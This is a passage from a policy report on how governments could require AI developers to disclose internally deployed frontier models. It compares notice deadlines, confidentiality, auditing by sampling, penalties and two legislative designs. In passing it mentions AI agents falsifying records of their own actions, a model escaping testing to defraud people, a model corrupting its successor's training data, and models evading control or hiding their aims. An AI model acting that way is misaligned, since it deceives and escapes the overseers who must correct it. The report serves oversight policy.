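| Report within 14 days of first use | 100% | At least 28 days |
| Notice within 72 hours of first use | 100% | At least 39 days |

The percentages assume that companies obey the rule and don't plan around it. A company could give staff a new model the day after a quarter ended, so that a 42-day private period would end before the next filing date.

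Quarterly reports work better for models that stay private longer. If the company files as soon as each quarter ends, a model that staff use for six months will always appear in at least one report, the first arriving on average 45 days after use begins. Officials would also eventually learn of a model that the company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Charnock and colleagues leave the definition of "significant change" to future work and don't set a deadline for reporting one. The 14 days that Delaney and colleagues allow would suit a full safety case, but a notice can come sooner because it takes little writing. If ten developers each started using eight new models a year, an agency would receive 80 notices, or about one every four or five days, few enough for a small office to read them all.

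Full reports should vary in length. Delaney and colleagues want the depth of each report to match the increase in capability or risk since the last one. A large increase would call for intensive testing, such as attempts to break the safeguards and trials of how much the model helps people do dangerous things. If little had changed, the company could refer to recent tests and update its figures for access, use and security incidents. This would save time, but it could encourage companies to reuse last quarter's text. The agency should therefore get the basic numbers every time, even when the company says nothing has changed.

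### Who should receive what

Most proposals divide the information into a public summary, a confidential report to government, and a restricted annex for the most sensitive details. Stix and colleagues would tell the public little more than which safety rules and oversight a company has in place. Delaney and colleagues compare their annex on insider threats to the results of penetration tests, in which a company hires experts to attack its own systems, because companies rarely publish those results either.

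Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate trade secrets and good reason to fear leaks, whether through a security breach or a transparency law. A federal statute would need its own exemption from public records requests, like the one in California's law. But much of what an emergency planner needs is not very valuable to a competitor. Knowing that nine people can copy L-5's weights would teach a rival almost nothing about how Larkfield trained it. The date of a large training run, or the share of computing that goes to research, is more revealing, so a company could report them in ranges or in the annex.

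A central store of reports is a harder problem, because one stolen file could describe the weaknesses of every major developer. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, studied similar risks in giving outside evaluators access to AI systems, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. Their seven categories of risk include accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work has ended. They recommend limiting access to what people need, setting time limits on it, and collecting as little data as possible. Their study excludes government regulators, but officials' login details can also be lost or stolen.

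An agency could follow this advice by reading the annex only on the developer's computers. However, it might then lose access during a cyberattack on the company, when it would most need the annex. The agency should keep its own copy of the emergency contacts, the locations of running copies of the AI system and the shutdown instructions, but leave descriptions of weaknesses in the company's monitoring only on the developer's computers.

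Disclosure could also make companies race, though Charnock and colleagues consider the overall risk minimal. Confidential reporting can keep a company's research figures from its competitors, but not from the government. A minister who learned that one company's research had doubled in speed might ask the others to catch up. The risk of a race is therefore a fairly strong objection to reporting the speed of research, but a weak one to reporting who can copy the weights or how to stop the model.

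Companies may also look less hard for problems if they have to disclose what they find. Charnock and colleagues take this concern from METR and suggest confidential reviews as part of the answer. Confidentiality helps protect companies from bad publicity, but they may fear the regulator just as much. A better rule would require certain tests whatever the results, and would never treat an honestly reported bad result as a violation.

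In the United States, developers might argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled at a preliminary stage against parts of two state reporting laws, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*. One law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. Both laws required companies to give opinions about controversial speech, so the rulings are much weaker precedents against a duty to report how many people can copy a model's files. A duty to argue that a model is acceptably safe is closer to a duty to give an opinion. A law that requires plain facts first, and the safety case in a separate clause, would be more likely to survive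 at least in part.

Proposals in Washington differ on which agency should be in charge. Anthropic's draft bill would put the Commerce Department in charge. Four senators from both parties announced a bill on 24 September that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC has experience punishing companies that deceive the public, but it doesn't prepare hospitals for an epidemic. If it received the notices, the law would have to require it to pass them quickly to agencies that do. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, reported in July that civilian and intelligence agencies did not appear to be coordinating their work on frontier models. Whichever agency receives the notices would also need staff on duty to open them. Australian officials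 took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

Some companies may worry more about the government itself than about leaks. Officials who know about an unreleased model could buy shares before the announcement, favour a rival, or put pressure on a company they dislike. In February 2026, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Whatever the merits of those decisions, a developer in such a dispute has reason to hesitate before disclosing its weaknesses to the same government.

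The law can reduce this danger by limiting what officials may use the reports for, banning them from trading on the information, and requiring a record of who opens each file, which an independent inspector general could review. Officials also shouldn't get general use of the models. An inspector has to see the logs of a helpful-only version but rarely needs to run it, and a government that could run it freely might become the small group with secret power that Stix and colleagues fear. None of this would restrain a government willing to ignore its own laws, which is a good reason to keep the reports short.

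### How an agency could check the claims

Kwon and Casper propose that companies keep auditable records of changes to their systems, test results and incidents, and that regulators inspect them periodically. Automated tools could also monitor the systems as they run. The records should include a copy that no AI agent can edit, since agents in the July attack on Hugging Face falsified some records of their own actions.

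Inspectors don't have to read everything. Larkfield says that experts reviewed 5,820 changes to its training pipeline. Suppose that for 5% of those changes, nobody actually opened the file. An inspector who picked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If the claim were false for only 1% of the changes, the chance of detection would fall to about 45%. Sampling can therefore catch widespread misreporting with little effort, but it will often miss a rare act of sabotage.

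The draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress relies on independent evaluators instead of government inspectors. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The 72 hours start only when the assessment ends, which could be months after employees got access to the model.

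The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed that government-certified auditors check whether each developer follows its own published safety framework, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. However, a company with a vague framework could easily pass such an audit.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft included audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If each audit took place on a single date, there would be only about a 23% chance that one fell inside a 42-day private period, so audits can check reports but are a poor substitute for notices. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft as a whole did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

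Critics doubt that agencies have the expertise to understand what they receive. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, argues for reporting requirements partly because they would let governments develop that expertise. The argument has some merit, since an official who has read 80 notices will know which answers look odd. But reading reports won't teach anyone how to test a monitoring system, so the agency would have to hire or borrow people who can. In the meantime, it can use headcounts, locations and phone numbers without knowing much about machine learning.

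Inspectors will also miss things that employees know. Kwon and Casper argue that whistleblower protections are essential because insiders may be the only reliable source on violations. The protections should cover contractors and all employees, not only people with safety jobs. Companies can fairly object that a broad right to speak would let someone leak trade secrets. The law could address most of this concern by protecting reports to a named government office but not the publication of technical details.

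### What should happen to companies that don't comply

A small fine won't persuade a large developer to report something embarrassing. If Larkfield had annual revenue of $5 billion, New York's highest penalty of $3 million would be 0.06% of that. Kwon and Casper suggest scaling penalties to revenue, and at 1% Larkfield would face a fine of $50 million. For a company without products, the law could base the penalty on research spending instead.

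They also suggest barring a company from releasing models until its internal use complies with the law. That would worry a company with customers waiting, but it wouldn't affect one that planned to keep its model private. A release date also puts everyone under pressure, so staff might rush the report to get the product out.

A third option is personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their internal systems can do or how the company uses them. This is the most useful penalty against a small group that wants to hide a model from its government, because the company might pay a fine for them. It should apply only to deliberate falsehoods. If executives faced prison for an honest mistake about the number of agents running overnight, their lawyers would make every report as vague as possible.

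The law should punish false reports much more heavily than late ones. A modest daily fine is enough to make a company send a notice, and a company that has missed a deadline should still be better off reporting late than staying silent.

Lawsuits could add to these penalties once someone has been hurt. *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses a proposal by Ball that would protect developers from some claims but preserve their liability for harm from internal deployment. If an OpenAI model escaped during testing and defrauded people, Ball writes, the company "could and likely should face tort liability". Victims could recover their losses, but a lawsuit would come too late to serve as a warning. Companies may write less candid reports if they expect victims' lawyers to read them, so the law might need a rule like the one that protects confidential documents shared with bank examiners.

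### Telling officials without asking permission

Stix and colleagues suggest that an agency might veto some decisions about internal use in high-stakes cases. A legislature could put that power and the disclosure duty in the same law, but it should keep the two procedures separate. If any notice could lead to a veto, companies would delay their notices and argue about whether a model was new. Employees would also have to wait while the agency decided.

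Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would report to the Commerce Department, but only a federal judge in Washington could order a model's suspension, at the department's request. Suspension would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other agency could suspend development, deployment or internal use.

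Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting who can switch off its models, particularly after June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The word "imminent" would cause problems for internal deployment, because a model that corrupted its successor's training data might do no harm outside the company for months. A judge could agree that the danger was serious and still have to refuse the order. The listed causes also leave out a small group that uses an obedient model to gain power by other means.

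Ball argues that a federal testing programme billed as voluntary has in practice become an involuntary approval regime, and that nobody knows what a developer must do to get a model cleared. A disclosure law could also become an approval regime if officials started phoning companies to say they weren't comfortable with a notice. To prevent this, the law could state that a notice needs no reply and that silence isn't approval. Any order to stop would have to be in writing and name the separate legal power behind it. The rule that silence isn't approval would also protect the public, because a developer shouldn't be able to claim after an accident that the government had approved the model.

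A duty to inform gives officials less power than some of them would want. With 39 days of warning, they could tell hospitals and software companies what to prepare for, but they would need a court order to stop anyone from using the model. Judges would have to be available at night to issue such orders in an emergency.

### A light design and a demanding one

These choices can be combined in many ways. The two designs below are each complete enough to turn into a law. They share a register and a 72-hour notice, because these two measures impose little burden and provide most of the warning time.

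| | Light design | Demanding design |
|---|---|---|
| **Who registers** | Developers above a revenue or research-spending threshold | The same, with an inventory of all internal models |
| **First notice** | One page within 72 hours of first use for work | The same |
| **Later reports** | Basic numbers every 90 days | Safety case within 14 days, updates after listed changes, numbers every 90 days |
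| **Who reads them** | One office, which can alert named agencies | The same office, with a restricted annex that officials read at the company |
| **Checks** | Whistleblowers, and documents on request | Resident inspectors, random samples of logs, unannounced shutdown drills |
| **Penalties** | Daily fines for lateness, a share of revenue for false reports | The same, with personal liability for deliberate falsehoods |
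| **Power to stop a model** | None in this law | A separate application to a court |

Suppose a company called Larkfield gave its staff access to a model, L-5, on 1 April and planned to announce it on 13 May. The disclosure notice would give the model's codename, how it differs from public models, how many people have each kind of access, which outside systems it can reach, and who can stop it.

| What officials would learn about L-5 | Light design | Demanding design |
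|---|---|---|
| That it exists | By 4 April | By 4 April |
| How many people can copy its weights | By 4 April, as Larkfield counts them | By 4 April, then checked against access records |
| That an agent ran for 61 hours | In the next quarterly report | Within days, if inspectors look at long sessions |
| That staff read only 150 of about 2,000 daily alerts | Only if they ask or someone tells them | In the safety case or from inspectors |
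| Whether experts really read the changes they approve | No | Probably, from samples and interviews |
| How long a shutdown takes | No | Yes, after the first drill |
| That an executive is secretly misusing it | Only from a whistleblower | Perhaps, from logs that the executive can't edit |
| That it is hiding its aims | No | Probably not |

The light design would work quite well for an honest company that understood its own systems. It would have helped less with the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have reported in good faith that their test environments were isolated, and nobody would have checked. Under the demanding design, an inspector might at least have caught Anthropic's mistake.

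The demanding design costs more and creates new security risks, since resident inspectors would need rare skills and each would know things that a foreign intelligence service would want to buy. A legislature could start with the light design and add inspectors first at the companies whose models have the most dangerous capabilities or the widest permissions. The first law should authorize the agency to add them, since passing a second law could take longer than training several new generations of models.
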